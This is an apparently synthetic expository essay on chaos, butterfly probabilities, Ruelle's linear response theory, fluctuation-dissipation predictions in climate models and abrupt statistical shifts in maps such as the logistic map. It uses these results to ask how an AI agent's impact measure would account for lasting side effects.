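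Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions for different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. In the one-hour version, small disturbances grew rapidly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The researchers do not claim that this growth is the real butterfly effect, and caution that disagreement with a physics-based model does not prove a machine-learned one wrong.

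If an agent had nearly perfect data and relied on one of these models, it would probably overestimate how far ahead it could predict the effects of its actions. The flaw matters less with current data. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect becomes the main source of error only once the initial uncertainty falls to about a tenth of its current size.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit more directly. They used GraphCast, another machine-learned model, and repeatedly adjusted its starting state until its forecast closely matched the weather that had followed. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, which reduced the ten-day error by 86 percent on average. For 61 of these times they used more precise arithmetic and a longer period. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and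 retained some measurable skill for 33.

But these forecasts depend on hindsight, because Vonich and Hakim had to know the later weather to find the adjustments. When they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, at four days. Many of the adjustments apparently compensated for GraphCast's faults. GraphCast is also one of the models in which Selz and Craig found no physically consistent butterfly effect. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence against a two-week limit in the real atmosphere. It also gives little evidence about ex-ante odds, which depend on what someone could know at the time of the act. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting states in real time.

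Within its prediction horizon, a well-informed agent could choose nudges by their results, so the probabilities it assigns to those results would not stay the same. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the atmosphere that would redirect Hurricane Fiona in a weather model. The unaltered forecast took the storm to Nova Scotia. With the changes, it turned towards the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States within two days and became much stronger. None of 1,000 random disturbances of similar average size came close to this result. The model was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, and the most important changes were to the large-scale weather around the storm, so the result does not show that a butterfly-sized nudge could do the same.

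### Chance without an observer

Gabriel Wu's essay *A Butterfly's View of Probability* proposes a definition of chance that doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge, even in a deterministic world. Take the exact present state of the universe, $U_0$, and consider all the universes within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it, where distance measures how much matter one would have to move or change. The probability of an event $A$ by time $t$ is the share of these universes in which it occurs:

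$$P_\varepsilon(A, t) = \Pr_{U \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } U_0}\left[A \text{ occurs by time } t\right].$$

If $\varepsilon$ is large, many of these universes are nothing like ours. If it is extremely small, chaos has no time to separate them, so the share is 0 or 1. Wu conjectures that for almost every real event, the share barely changes over a wide range of $\varepsilon$ in between, and calls this stable value the event's butterfly probability.

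The doubling map behaves this way. For a storm at step 28, the share is about 10 percent for any arc much longer than $2^{-28}$, and falls to 0 or rises to 100 percent for much shorter arcs. For a storm at step 100, the share stays near 10 percent until the arc is as short as about $2^{-100}$. A nudge much smaller than the arc hardly changes which states the arc contains, so it barely changes the butterfly probability.

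Wu acknowledges that nobody could calculate a butterfly probability for the real world. The definition gives a probability of 0 or 1 to events too soon for chaos to affect, such as a coin landing in the next second. It doesn't specify exactly how to spread probability over the nearby universes, although Poincaré's argument about roulette wheels suggests that any smooth choice would give nearly the same answer.

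Butterfly probabilities can differ sharply from everyone's forecasts. Once everyone has voted, the butterfly probability that Alice wins is 0 or 1, because tiny disturbances will not change what is in the ballot boxes. Swapping the labels flips that probability from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, even if nobody knows who is ahead.

Turbulence may provide a stronger basis for physical chance, through what physicists call spontaneous stochasticity. The distribution of outcomes then stops depending on the size of the initial noise as the noise shrinks towards zero. A particle that moves away from zero at a speed equal to the cube root of its distance illustrates the idea. In the standard theory of turbulence, speed differences across an eddy grow with its size according to the same cube-root law. If the particle starts at a distance $\varepsilon$ from zero, its distance after a time $t$ is

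$$x(t) = \left(\varepsilon^{2/3} + \tfrac{2}{3}t\right)^{3/2}.$$

At $t = 1.5$, a particle that started 0.001 from zero is at a distance of 1.015, and one that started a millionth from zero is at 1.00015. Under ordinary exponential growth, the distance at $t = 1.5$ would shrink towards zero as the starting distance did. If noise is equally likely to place the particle slightly to the left or right of zero, the particle has a 50 percent chance of ending up near $-1$ and a 50 percent chance of ending up near $+1$, however weak the noise is.

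This example also shows that the statistical reply needs more than independence from the size of the noise. The details of a small disturbance must not affect the probabilities either. If the noise is about a billionth and an agent pushes the particle a millionth to the right, every copy goes right, and the chance of that outcome rises from 50 to 100 percent.

Bandak and colleagues argued in 2024 that turbulence has this further property. They proposed that the statistics of a turbulent flow soon become the same whatever small noise disturbs it, and that the thermal motion of molecules is enough noise. They relied on theoretical estimates and simulations of a simplified model of turbulence, and left open whether the full equations of fluid motion behave the same way. If they do, then after a finite time the flow has physical chances that do not depend on any observer, and a butterfly's flap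 would only replace one source of small noise with another.

An agent cannot calculate physical chances exactly, but it could estimate how much its act would change them. For each state the world might be in, it would average over tiny disturbances to estimate the chances with and without the act, then take the size of the difference. It would then average these differences over its uncertainty about which state is the real one. For a hurricane that the agent's waste heat displaces months later, the expected change is close to zero. For the swapped ballot boxes, the change is 1 whoever is ahead, so the agent cannot lower the penalty by refusing to look inside. For a substance with a 1 percent chance of being toxic, the expected change would be 0.01. A poison that the agent does not suspect would still escape the penalty, because the agent can estimate physical chances only from what it knows.

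## How a lasting change shifts long-run statistics

A one-off release of waste heat by an agent may displace a hurricane months later without changing the odds that one strikes. The same reasoning does not apply to a factory that the agent builds and leaves running, because each day's heat arrives before the effect of the previous days' heat has died away. A single function describes the effects of both, and it can be used to estimate in advance how much a lasting change will shift the long-run statistics.

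### One response function for a pulse and a step

Take a measurable quantity $A$, such as the temperature in a valley, and average it over an ensemble. At time 0, give every copy in the ensemble a brief push of strength $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the average at a later time $t$ changes in proportion to it:

$$\Delta_{\text{pulse}}(t) = \varepsilon\, G(t).$$

$G$ is the response function. In a mixing system, $G(t)$ falls to zero as the ensemble forgets the push.

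A lasting change is a push that starts at time 0 and continues with strength $\varepsilon$ per unit of time. It amounts to a long row of brief pushes. The one that acts during a short interval $ds$ at time $s$ has strength $\varepsilon\,ds$, and by time $t$ it contributes $\varepsilon\, G(t-s)\,ds$. Small responses simply add up, so

$$\Delta_{\text{step}}(t) = \varepsilon \int_0^t G(t-s)\,ds = \varepsilon \int_0^t G(s)\,ds.$$

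*Fluctuation-Dissipation* (2008), a review of response theory in physics, uses the same integral for a constant push.

In the simplest case, $G(t) = g\,e^{-t/\tau}$. Here $g$ is the immediate effect of a push of unit strength, and $\tau$ is the time in which the effect falls to 37 percent of its initial size. The two responses are then

$$\Delta_{\text{pulse}}(t) = \varepsilon g\, e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{step}}(t) = \varepsilon g \tau \left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right).$$

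The first tends to zero and the second tends to $\varepsilon g \tau$. Suppose one day of the factory's heat warms the valley by 0.01 degrees on average, and $\tau$ is 100 days.

| Days since the start | Warming from a single day of heat | Warming if the factory keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.0005 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000005 | 1.00 |

If the factory keeps running, it eventually warms the valley by one degree, 100 times as much as it did on its first day. If it closes, the warming fades over about the same 100 days. A change therefore counts as lasting only if it continues for a long time compared with $\tau$. A factory that closes after ten days has much the same effect as one push of ten times the strength.

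If the motion conserves a quantity, such as the total energy of billiard balls on a frictionless table, $G$ never falls to zero, and a continuing push keeps shifting the quantity's average further.

A butterfly that flaps all summer also pushes the air every day, but in many directions, so to first order the effects of its pushes on an average cancel over time. The factory's effects don't cancel this way because it always adds heat.

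### Ruelle's formula

The response function can be calculated from the rules of the undisturbed system. Let those rules be $dx/dt = F(x)$, where $x$ is the state, and let the lasting change add a small term $\varepsilon X(x)$. $X$ gives the direction and relative strength of the push in each state. Write $f^t(x)$ for the state that the undisturbed system reaches a time $t$ after $x$, and use angle brackets for an average over its physical measure. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle (2009), in *A review of linear response theory for general differentiable dynamical systems*, gives a formula for the shift in the long-run average of $A$, which in this notation is

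$$\delta\langle A \rangle = \varepsilon \int_0^\infty \big\langle X(x) \cdot \nabla_x A(f^t(x)) \big\rangle\, dt.$$

The gradient $\nabla_x A(f^t(x))$ is the change in the later value of $A$ per unit of displacement of the starting state in each direction. Its product with $X$ is the effect of the push from one starting state. The average in angle brackets is $G(t)$, so the whole expression is the step response after infinite time.

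This integral can be finite even though the gradient in a chaotic system grows like $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. As the gradient grows, its sign also changes over smaller and smaller distances between starting states. After a long time, the same push raises $A$ for one starting state and lowers it for a close neighbour, so the average effect over all starting states is close to zero.

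Ruelle explains this by splitting the push into two parts, one along directions in which nearby trajectories converge and one along directions in which they separate. The effect of the first part shrinks exponentially. For the second part, the physical measure is smooth along the separating directions, so one can integrate by parts. This moves the derivative from $A(f^t(x))$, which varies wildly, to the much smoother push. The result is a correlation between the starting state and the later value of $A$. In a system that mixes quickly, this correlation soon fades, so averages can respond smoothly even though trajectories do not.

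In the doubling map the cancellation can be exact. Suppose that after each doubling something moves the state by $\varepsilon \sin(2\pi x)/(2\pi)$, a slight push towards the halfway point of the circle. Let $A(x) = \cos(2\pi x)$. The response $n$ steps after a push is

$$G(n) = -2^n \int_0^1 \sin(2\pi x)\, \sin(2\pi\, 2^n x)\, dx.$$

Small differences along a trajectory grow by the factor $2^n$, which exceeds a million after 20 steps. But the integral is zero for every $n \geq 1$, and $G(0) = -1/2$.

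The push also affects storms, which occur when the state is in the first tenth of the circle. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the push never moves the state by more than 0.0016 of the circle. In an ensemble that starts evenly spread, a single push lowers the chance of a storm at that step from 10 to 9.91 percent. At the next step, the chance returns to within about a thousandth of a percentage point of 10 percent. If the push acts at every step, storms occur in 9.91 percent of steps for as long as it continues.

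Ruelle's theorem applies to smooth quantities $A$ in uniformly hyperbolic systems. At every point of such a system's attractor, all directions except the direction of motion either shrink or stretch exponentially, at rates above a fixed minimum. Nobody has shown that the atmosphere is uniformly hyperbolic. Physicists often assume that large chaotic systems behave for practical purposes as if they were, which is called the chaotic hypothesis. This assumption can fail, and the long-run statistics of some systems jump in response to a small lasting change.

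### Van Kampen's objection

In 1971 the physicist Nico van Kampen attacked this kind of reasoning in a paper called "The Case Against Linear Response Theory". The usual derivation assumed that a weak force shifts the path of every particle in proportion to the force. If the paths are chaotic, that can be true only briefly. As *On the Fluctuation-Dissipation Relation in non-equilibrium and non-Hamiltonian systems* (2019) sets out the argument, an initial shift $\delta_0$ reaches the size $L$ of the system's ordinary fluctuations after a time of about

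$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{L}{\delta_0},$$

and from then on it cannot be proportional to anything. A weaker force hardly helps, because making the shift a million times smaller adds only about $14/\lambda$ to this time.

Van Kampen applied the argument to electrons in a wire, but later accounts disagree about his figure. According to *Microscopic chaos and transport in thermostated dynamical systems*, he found that linear response would hold only for electric fields up to $10^{-18}$ volts per centimetre. *Out-of-equilibrium generalized fluctuation-dissipation relations* (2012) gives a limit of $10^{-20}$ volts per metre for the response to stay linear for one second. Both limits are far too low. A household copper wire carrying ten amps has a field of about a tenth of a volt per metre, and its current is still proportional to the voltage, as Ohm's law requires.

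He accepted Ohm's law. *Electronic Transport in Metallic Systems and Generalized Kinetic Equations* (2011) explains that he objected to the theory's logic, not its results. A current can be proportional to the voltage even if no electron's path responds proportionally, so a derivation that relies on the paths doing so has not explained the current.

The main reply is that linear response concerns probability distributions. *Steady-State Electrical Conduction in the Periodic Lorentz Gas* supports this with a model in which a particle bounces between fixed obstacles in an electric field. Nearby paths separate exponentially, yet there is a rigorous proof that the average current responds linearly to the field. The physicist Ryogo Kubo, whose derivation van Kampen had criticised, went further and suggested that unstable trajectories help, because instability causes mixing, which makes distributions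 stable.

This answers the objection to the results, but much of the objection to the derivation still holds. *Response theory* (2020) calls van Kampen's criticisms of the naive derivation fully justified, and expects linear response to work only in descriptions coarse enough for the unobserved details to act as noise. *Miniatures on Open Quantum Systems* (2026) still treats the long-time limit as the hard problem of the theory. The difficulty is the order of two limits. The standard formulas come from letting the force shrink to zero for a fixed time and then letting the time grow. A lasting change requires letting the time grow first and then shrinking the force, and someone has to prove that both orders give the same answer.

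### The Lorenz model at ρ = 28

Lorenz's model of 1963 is small enough to try both orders on a computer. Its equations are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z.$$

The Lorenz equations describe a layer of fluid between a warm plate below and a cool plate above. The number $\rho$ is proportional to the temperature difference between the plates, and $z$ is related to the flow of heat between them. The standard values, $\sigma = 10$, $\beta = 8/3$ and $\rho = 28$, make the motion chaotic. Raising $\rho$ and keeping it at the higher value is a lasting change.

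Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, ran the model at many values of $\rho$, spaced 0.005 apart. Their longest runs lasted about 131 time units, or roughly a hundred circuits of the attractor. The averages of $z$, plotted against $\rho$, lay close to a straight line with a slope of 0.96. They fitted this line over a wide range of $\rho$, so the slope at 28 may differ slightly. *Sensitivity analysis on chaotic dynamical system by Non-Intrusive Least Square Shadowing (NILSS)* (2016) reports a slope of approximately 1 for every $\rho$ tested, and *Periodic Shadowing Sensitivity Analysis of Chaotic Systems* (2018) gives about 1.017. Raising $\rho$ from 28 to 29 therefore raises the long-run mean of $z$ by about 1.

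Lea and colleagues also calculated derivatives along single trajectories. For each fixed starting state, they differentiated the average of $z$ over the run with respect to $\rho$. For $\rho$ between 25 and 30, the size of this derivative grew with the length of the run as $e^{0.933t}$, a factor of about 130 million over 20 time units. In their longest runs, which included larger values of $\rho$, some derivatives reached the order of $10^{100}$. The true derivative of the long-run average is about 1, so longer runs make the single-trajectory estimate worse.

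One pair of runs shows where these numbers come from. When Lea and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 57 to 57.175 and ran the model for 2.26 time units, the average of $z$ went down. The change in $\rho$ had put the system on a different path, and over such a short run this chance difference in path affected the average more than the extra heating did. A graph of the average against $\rho$ therefore has bumps. As the run length $t$ increases, the bumps get lower in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, but they also get closer together so quickly that their sides get steeper.

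A simple formula behaves in the same way:

$$h_n(\rho) = \rho + \frac{\sin(n^2 \rho)}{n}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, $h_n$ never differs from $\rho$ by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between $-999$ and $1{,}001$. As $n$ grows, the graph approaches a straight line with slope 1, while the swings in its slope grow without limit. Lea and colleagues suspected that even the infinitely long average of $z$ has no well-defined slope. Their calculations do not show this, because the bumps vanish as the averaging time grows and may leave a smooth curve. Ruelle noted in 2009 that the Lorenz system seemed to respond smoothly in numerical studies, and said that a mathematical study would be very desirable.

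Very short runs avoid the explosion but give an answer that is too small, because the heat flow needs time to adjust. Lea and colleagues mention a 1986 study that used derivatives over ten days to estimate how much doubled carbon dioxide would warm a model of the atmosphere. It found 0.12 degrees. Models with a responsive ocean gave between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, largely because the sea surface takes much longer than ten days to warm.

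Lea and colleagues looked for an intermediate segment length. They cut a long run into 299 segments of 0.44 time units, each about one circuit of the attractor, and averaged the derivatives. The result was usually within about 10 percent of the true slope, though somewhat low for $\rho$ below 40. Segments of 0.66 time units reduced this bias but increased the scatter. They doubted that the method would work in a full climate model, where chaos operates on many time scales and there may be no suitable length.

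Least squares shadowing avoids the explosion by letting the starting state change. When $\rho$ changes, the method looks for a trajectory of the changed system that stays close to the original one for the whole run, even if it starts from a slightly different state. Because almost all starting states share the same long-run averages, changing the start should not affect those averages, and the small difference between the two trajectories is due to $\rho$. *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations* (2012) reports accurate and consistent slopes from short trajectories for $\rho$ between 24.74 and 31. The method assumes that the trajectory it finds is typical. The theory behind it also requires uniform hyperbolicity, which the Lorenz system does not strictly have, according to *Adjoint sensitivity analysis on chaotic dynamical systems* (2018). In the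 variant tested there, the results began to oscillate as $\rho$ increased and the system moved further from that condition.

### Predicting the response from undisturbed variability

All these calculations require a model in which we can change $\rho$. For the real atmosphere, Leith (1975), in *Climate Response and Fluctuation Dissipation*, suggested using the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which predicts a system's response to a disturbance from how it varies when undisturbed. Branstator, Gritsun and Majda followed this suggestion in *Atmospheric sensitivity to tropical heating as determined from the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem* to predict the response to any pattern of heating. Linearising the equations of motion instead would have left out important processes.

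The idea is that a push has the same effect as a spontaneous fluctuation of the same size and shape. If the valley happens to be slightly warm one day, the average speed at which such warm spells fade shows how fast the effect of a day's factory heat would fade. In general,

$$G(t) = \big\langle A(x(t))\, B(x(0)) \big\rangle, \qquad B = -\nabla \cdot X - X \cdot \nabla \ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the undisturbed system. $B$ measures how much more or less common each state becomes immediately after the push.

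Suppose the only variable is the valley's temperature, it follows a bell curve with variance $s^2$, and the push is the same in every state. Then $B$ is the temperature's deviation from its mean divided by $s^2$, and $G(t)$ is the autocorrelation, the correlation between the temperature now and the temperature a time $t$ later. If the autocorrelation is $e^{-t/\tau}$, the long-run shift is the daily push multiplied by $\tau$. *The fluctuation-dissipation theorem* (2017) gives this product as a crude approximation for more complicated systems. If warm spells in the valley's old weather records fade with a $\tau$ of 100 days, an observer could predict before the factory is built that its push of 0.01 degrees a day would add up to 1 degree.

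The method needs a smooth density $p$, which a deterministic system has only if its ensembles do not contract on average (Santos Gutiérrez, 2022). Friction makes them contract onto an attractor, and Ruelle points out that a push away from the attractor is not equivalent to any spontaneous fluctuation, because the undisturbed system never leaves the attractor. Filling the air with a gas the atmosphere had never contained would be such a push by an agent, and no weather record could show the response. Random noise in the equations smooths the density and removes the formal problem, but the record must still contain enough fluctuations similar to the push.

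### A test in a climate model

Lucarini, Ragone and Lunkeit (2015), in *Predicting Climate Change using Response Theory*, avoided this difficulty by measuring the response function directly. They used PLASIM, a simplified climate model with about 100,000 variables, compared with 100 million or more in the most advanced models of the time. PLASIM's ocean is a layer 50 metres deep without currents, and for this experiment the model had no seasons or day-night cycle.

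They first ran the model for 2,400 years with carbon dioxide at 360 parts per million. They then started 200 new runs from states ten years apart in the first run, doubled the carbon dioxide at the start of each, and followed each for 200 years. Because the carbon dioxide stayed doubled, the change was a step, and the response to a step is the integral of $G$. They therefore got $G$ from the rate at which the average over the 200 runs changed.

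They then used $G$ to predict a different scenario, in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year until it has doubled after about 70 years. For a push whose strength $\varepsilon(s)$ varies over time, the response is

$$\Delta(t) = \int_0^t G(t-s)\,\varepsilon(s)\,ds.$$

The warming influence of carbon dioxide grows with the logarithm of its concentration, so a rise of 1 percent a year increases that influence at a constant rate. Another 200 model runs with this gradual increase tested the prediction.

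Doubling the gas eventually warmed the model's surface by about 4.9 degrees and increased global rainfall by 11.6 percent. The predictions for the gradual scenario almost always stayed within the spread of the 200 new runs, for both temperature and rainfall, but were slightly too low between about years 40 and 60. Lucarini and colleagues traced the underestimated warming to high latitudes, especially to coasts with sea ice. Melting ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. A linear method cannot represent this feedback accurately.

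Local predictions were less reliable. In regions with sea ice, the error was about as large as the warming itself after 20 years, but much smaller after 60. Rainfall predictions had large errors of opposite sign at different latitudes, which offset one another in the global average. These errors arose because strong warming moves tropical rain belts and storm paths. An agent that relied on such a calculation could predict total global rainfall correctly and still misjudge the odds of drought in a particular country.

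When $G$ was estimated from only 20 of the 200 runs, the temperature predictions barely changed, but some rainfall predictions fell outside the spread of the test runs. Rainfall varies more from year to year, so its response takes more runs to detect.

Lucarini and colleagues also used $G$ to calculate when a change would become visible. The model's global temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.24 degrees. They judged that a single run would almost certainly look different from the undisturbed climate once the expected warming reached four standard deviations, or about 1 degree. For increases of up to 1 percent a year, the time needed to reach that point was inversely proportional to the rate. Researchers can therefore use the response function to predict a shift in the odds decades before anyone could detect it in the one real climate.

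The test shows that a response measured in one scenario predicts another scenario in the same model, but not that the real climate has the same response function. A model without a deep ocean also cannot represent changes that take centuries.

### Predicting whole distributions

The statistical reply concerns the probabilities of events such as heat waves, which the mean temperature does not determine. These probabilities are also averages. If $A$ is 1 when a heat wave occurs and 0 when it does not, the average of $A$ is the probability of a heat wave. A slightly smoothed version of $A$ meets Ruelle's condition.

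Linear response becomes less accurate for larger changes and rarer events. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and a hot day is at least two standard deviations above the mean. Hot days then occur 2.3 percent of the time. If the climate warms by a tenth of a standard deviation, linear response predicts 2.8 percent, and the correct figure is 2.9. If it warms by half a standard deviation, linear response predicts 5.0 percent, and the correct figure is 6.7. For days at least four standard deviations above the original mean, warming of half a standard deviation multiplies the probability by about 7, while linear response predicts a factor of 3.

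*Predicting Forced Responses of Probability Distributions via the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem* (Giorgini, Falasca and Souza, 2025) extends Leith's approach from averages to the shape of the distribution. The method predicts changes in the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). It can then reconstruct the new distribution from these four numbers by choosing the distribution that matches them and adds the least further information.

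Earlier work usually assumed that $p$ was a bell curve. Giorgini and colleagues instead estimate the score, $\nabla \ln p$, which is all the formula for $B$ requires from $p$. They move each data point by a small random amount, sort the moved points into clusters and average the movements within each cluster. More points move from crowded regions into sparse ones than the other way round, so the average movement is away from the crowded regions. Reversing and rescaling this average gives the score, and a neural network fills in the values between clusters. AI systems that generate images also use the score.

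They tested the method on three small models driven by random noise:

- In a model of slow climate variability with a single variable, they could calculate the exact response, and the method matched it almost perfectly.
- A three-variable model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, includes short bursts of wind. They reduced the damping of these bursts by 20 percent, which makes strong El Niño events more common. The predictions agreed closely with direct simulations.
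- A six-variable model of the atmosphere switches between persistent flow patterns. The predictions were again close to the simulated response, for all six variables.

Assuming a bell curve generally gave good predictions of changes in the mean but clearly wrong predictions for the other three measures. An agent that made this assumption might correctly report that average temperatures would hardly change but miss an increase in extremes.

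Giorgini and colleagues had long records of every variable in these models, but records of the real climate are short and cover only a small part of its state. For the real climate, the researchers suggest modelling a few slow variables and treating everything faster as noise, but say that choosing the variables takes physical insight and cannot be automated. The approach is still developing. *Score-Based Modeling of Effective Langevin Dynamics with State-Dependent Mobility* (2026) uses scores to build simplified noisy models in which the effect of a push depends on the current state.

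### What an agent would have to count

A factory shifts the odds of different kinds of weather for as long as it runs, unlike a single flap of a butterfly's wings. An agent can estimate this shift without predicting the weather on any particular day, so the agent cannot excuse the shift on the grounds that the weather is chaotic.

The effect may still be tiny. A 100-megawatt data centre adds about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubled carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre and eventually warms PLASIM by 4.9 degrees. If the planet responded to both kinds of heating in the same way, the data centre would warm it by about a quarter of a millionth of a degree. This estimate is rough because a response function applies only to heating with the same spatial pattern, and the area around the data centre would warm far more. But almost any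 lasting change moves the distribution a little, so the instruction needs a tolerance. Without one, an agent would have to keep every probability exactly the same and could not leave anything running.

Whether a tolerance prevents lasting warming depends on what the agent compares its actions with. If the agent applied the stepwise inaction baseline of attainable utility preservation to the valley's temperature, it would compare running the factory for another day with stopping it that morning. Each day's heat adds at most 0.01 degrees, and the baseline already includes the warming from earlier days. With a tolerance of 0.02 degrees, the agent would approve running the factory every day, even if the valley eventually warmed by a degree. To detect the total warming, it has to compare the whole plan with a world in which the factory never runs.

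When the response is linear, the effects of separate small changes add up, even if different agents make them. If a hundred agents each run a plant that warms the valley by 0.01 degrees in the long run, each agent stays within the tolerance, but together they warm the valley by one degree.

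## When long-run statistics change abruptly

If a system's response is linear, an agent that halves a lasting change also halves its effect on the odds of later events. In some chaotic systems, a tiny lasting change shifts the long-run frequencies of events far more than a linear response would. In systems with more than one attractor, even a one-off disturbance can permanently change those frequencies.

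### Chaos interrupted by cycles

The logistic map is a simple model of an animal population that breeds once a year. Its state $x$ is the population as a share of the largest that the model allows, and each year

$$x \to a x (1 - x).$$

Here $a$ is the growth rate. At $a = 3.8$ the population varies chaotically and visits every part of the range from about 0.18 to 0.95. At $a = 3.83$ almost every starting state leads to a three-year cycle with values near 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. If an agent raised the growth rate from 3.8 to 3.83, an increase of less than one percent, and kept it there, years with a population between 0.6 and 0.9 would stop occurring once the cycle had set in.

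The cycle also ends mixing. A large enough one-off disturbance, such as one very bad spring, can delay the cycle by a year, so every later peak comes a year late. As with the frictionless pendulum, the long-run frequencies stay the same, but the odds for a particular year change permanently.

Baladi (2014), in *Linear response, or else*, explains that the values of the growth rate $a$ that produce chaos have a positive total length but contain no interval. A growth rate picked at random therefore has a nonzero chance of being chaotic, but between any two chaotic values, however close, there are others that produce a stable cycle.

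Many of these cycles are harmless, because a very long cycle can visit each range of values about as often as chaotic motion does. But Baladi cites a proof that some chaotic growth rates have values of $a$ arbitrarily close to them whose stable cycles spend nearly all their time near a few points. At those growth rates, an arbitrarily small lasting change can shift the long-run frequencies by a fixed amount. Staying among chaotic growth rates doesn't fully solve the problem, since mathematicians have also constructed sequences of chaotic values that converge without their statistics converging.

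### Effects that shrink like a square root

Even where the statistics do vary continuously, they can move out of proportion to the change. The reason is that the curve $ax(1-x)$ is flat at its top, where $x = 1/2$. States within a distance $h$ of $1/2$ all land within $ah^2$ of the maximum, $a/4$, so they pile up there. If the density of states near $1/2$ is $\rho$, the share of years in which the population comes within $d$ of the maximum is about

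$$2\rho\sqrt{d/a}.$$

Suppose farmers call any year with a population above 0.95 a plague year. At $a = 3.8$ the maximum population is exactly 0.95, so there are no plagues. If an agent raises $a$ by 0.000004, the maximum rises by a millionth. With $\rho$ about 1, and provided the motion stays chaotic, plagues occur in about 0.1 percent of years. Raising $a$ by a hundred times as much brings plagues in about 1 percent of years, only ten times as many. The effect per unit of change in $a$ therefore grows without limit as the change gets smaller.

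Choosing events whose limits are far from the maximum does not avoid this, because each step carries the existing pile-ups to new places while another forms at the top. *On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem* (Gottwald, Wormell and Wouters, 2016) describes the result as a density full of spikes. The $n$th spike is lower by a factor of about $\alpha^{n/2}$, where $\alpha$ is the average stretching per step, but it moves about $\alpha^n$ times as fast when $a$ changes. Its contribution to the derivative of the density therefore grows like $\alpha^{n/2}$, and the sum over all spikes diverges.

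Baladi reports a theorem, proved with Benedicks and Schnellmann, that makes the square-root relationship precise. At certain growth rates, the long-run average of some smooth quantity shifts in proportion to $\sqrt{|\Delta a|}$ along a sequence of chaotic values that approach the original rate. At almost every chaotic growth rate, the shifts are at most slightly larger than this, provided the rate is compared only with suitable chaotic neighbours. The growth rates in the first result are rare, and Baladi leaves open what share of the values near them produces square-root shifts.

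The averages of other maps change less abruptly. The tent map has a sharp corner instead of a rounded top, and its averages can shift in proportion to $\varepsilon \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ when the rule changes by $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, this expression is about 14 millionths, whereas $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 1,000 millionths. *Linear response due to singularities* (Bahsoun and Galatolo, 2023) proves that linear response returns if the corner becomes a cusp, where the slope is infinite. States near a cusp spread apart too strongly to pile up.

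That result may help explain the near-straight line that Lea and colleagues found in Lorenz's three-variable model. Bahsoun and Galatolo say that for the Lorenz system itself, mathematicians have proved only that the long-run statistics vary continuously.

### How much data reveals the failure

Gottwald and colleagues studied how much data it takes to detect that the logistic map's response is not linear. They ran the map at 20 chaotic growth rates near 3.8, spaced about four millionths apart, and tested whether the averages of $x$ lay on a straight line to within sampling error. With 100,000 steps at each growth rate, a straight line fitted well. They needed more than 600,000 steps to detect the nonlinearity reliably. If each step were a day, that would be over 1,600 years of observations at every growth rate. Smaller changes require more data, in roughly inverse proportion to their size.

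The researchers detected the failure after 30,000 steps, using a quantity that responds only to one narrow spike near $x = 0.573$. To construct this quantity, they had to know where the spike was and how far it would move, and nobody has comparable knowledge of the atmosphere.

The long wait also shows that the failure can be unimportant in practice. By their figures, the averages typically differed from the line by less than 0.2 percent of the standard deviation of $x$ used in the test. An agent with a sensible tolerance could ignore such a shift in the average, but it could less easily ignore the plagues in the earlier example, because an event that had never occurred would now occur every thousand years or so.

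Predicting the effect in advance is harder. Gottwald and colleagues applied the fluctuation-dissipation theorem to records of the undisturbed map, after smoothing the spiky density so that it had a slope. The predictions depended on the amount of smoothing and matched the actual response poorly. The same procedure worked for a version of the doubling map, which does respond linearly. An agent that relied on past records would get a definite answer in both cases and could not tell from the calculation which one was unreliable.

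Gottwald and colleagues share the general belief that large systems with many time scales behave as if they were noisy, so that large-scale quantities respond linearly unless the system is close to a critical point. But they warn that a response that looks linear in a short record is weak evidence for this belief. They do not claim that the climate behaves like the logistic map.

### Rough statistics in an El Niño model

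The problem also occurs in a model that is closer to the real climate than one-variable maps are. In *Rough parameter dependence in climate models and the role of Ruelle-Pollicott resonances* (2014), Chekroun, Neelin and colleagues studied a simplified model of El Niño with about 400 variables. They varied a parameter that affects how long waves take to cross the equatorial Pacific. They simulated 8,800 years for each of 201 values of the parameter, covering a range of about 7 percent.

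They did this for two versions of the model. In the version that mixed quickly, the statistics of sea-surface temperature mostly changed smoothly within the chaotic stretches and jumped only where chaos gave way to regular cycles. The slowly mixing version had a strong oscillation with a period of about four years, and its statistics jumped even between neighbouring parameter values where the model was chaotic. In one case, changing the parameter by less than 0.06 percent raised the skewness of the temperatures from 9.5 percent to 13.5 percent above its value at the start of the range.

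A system with two states illustrates why slow mixing matters. Let a region be either wet or dry, with a probability $p$ each year that a wet region turns dry and a probability $q$ that a dry region turns wet. In the long run it is wet for a share

$$\frac{q}{p+q}$$

of the time. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.25, the region is wet half the time, and raising $p$ by 0.001 lowers the share from 50 to 49.9 percent. If both are 0.001, so that wet and dry spells last a thousand years on average, the same increase in $p$ lowers the share to 33 percent.

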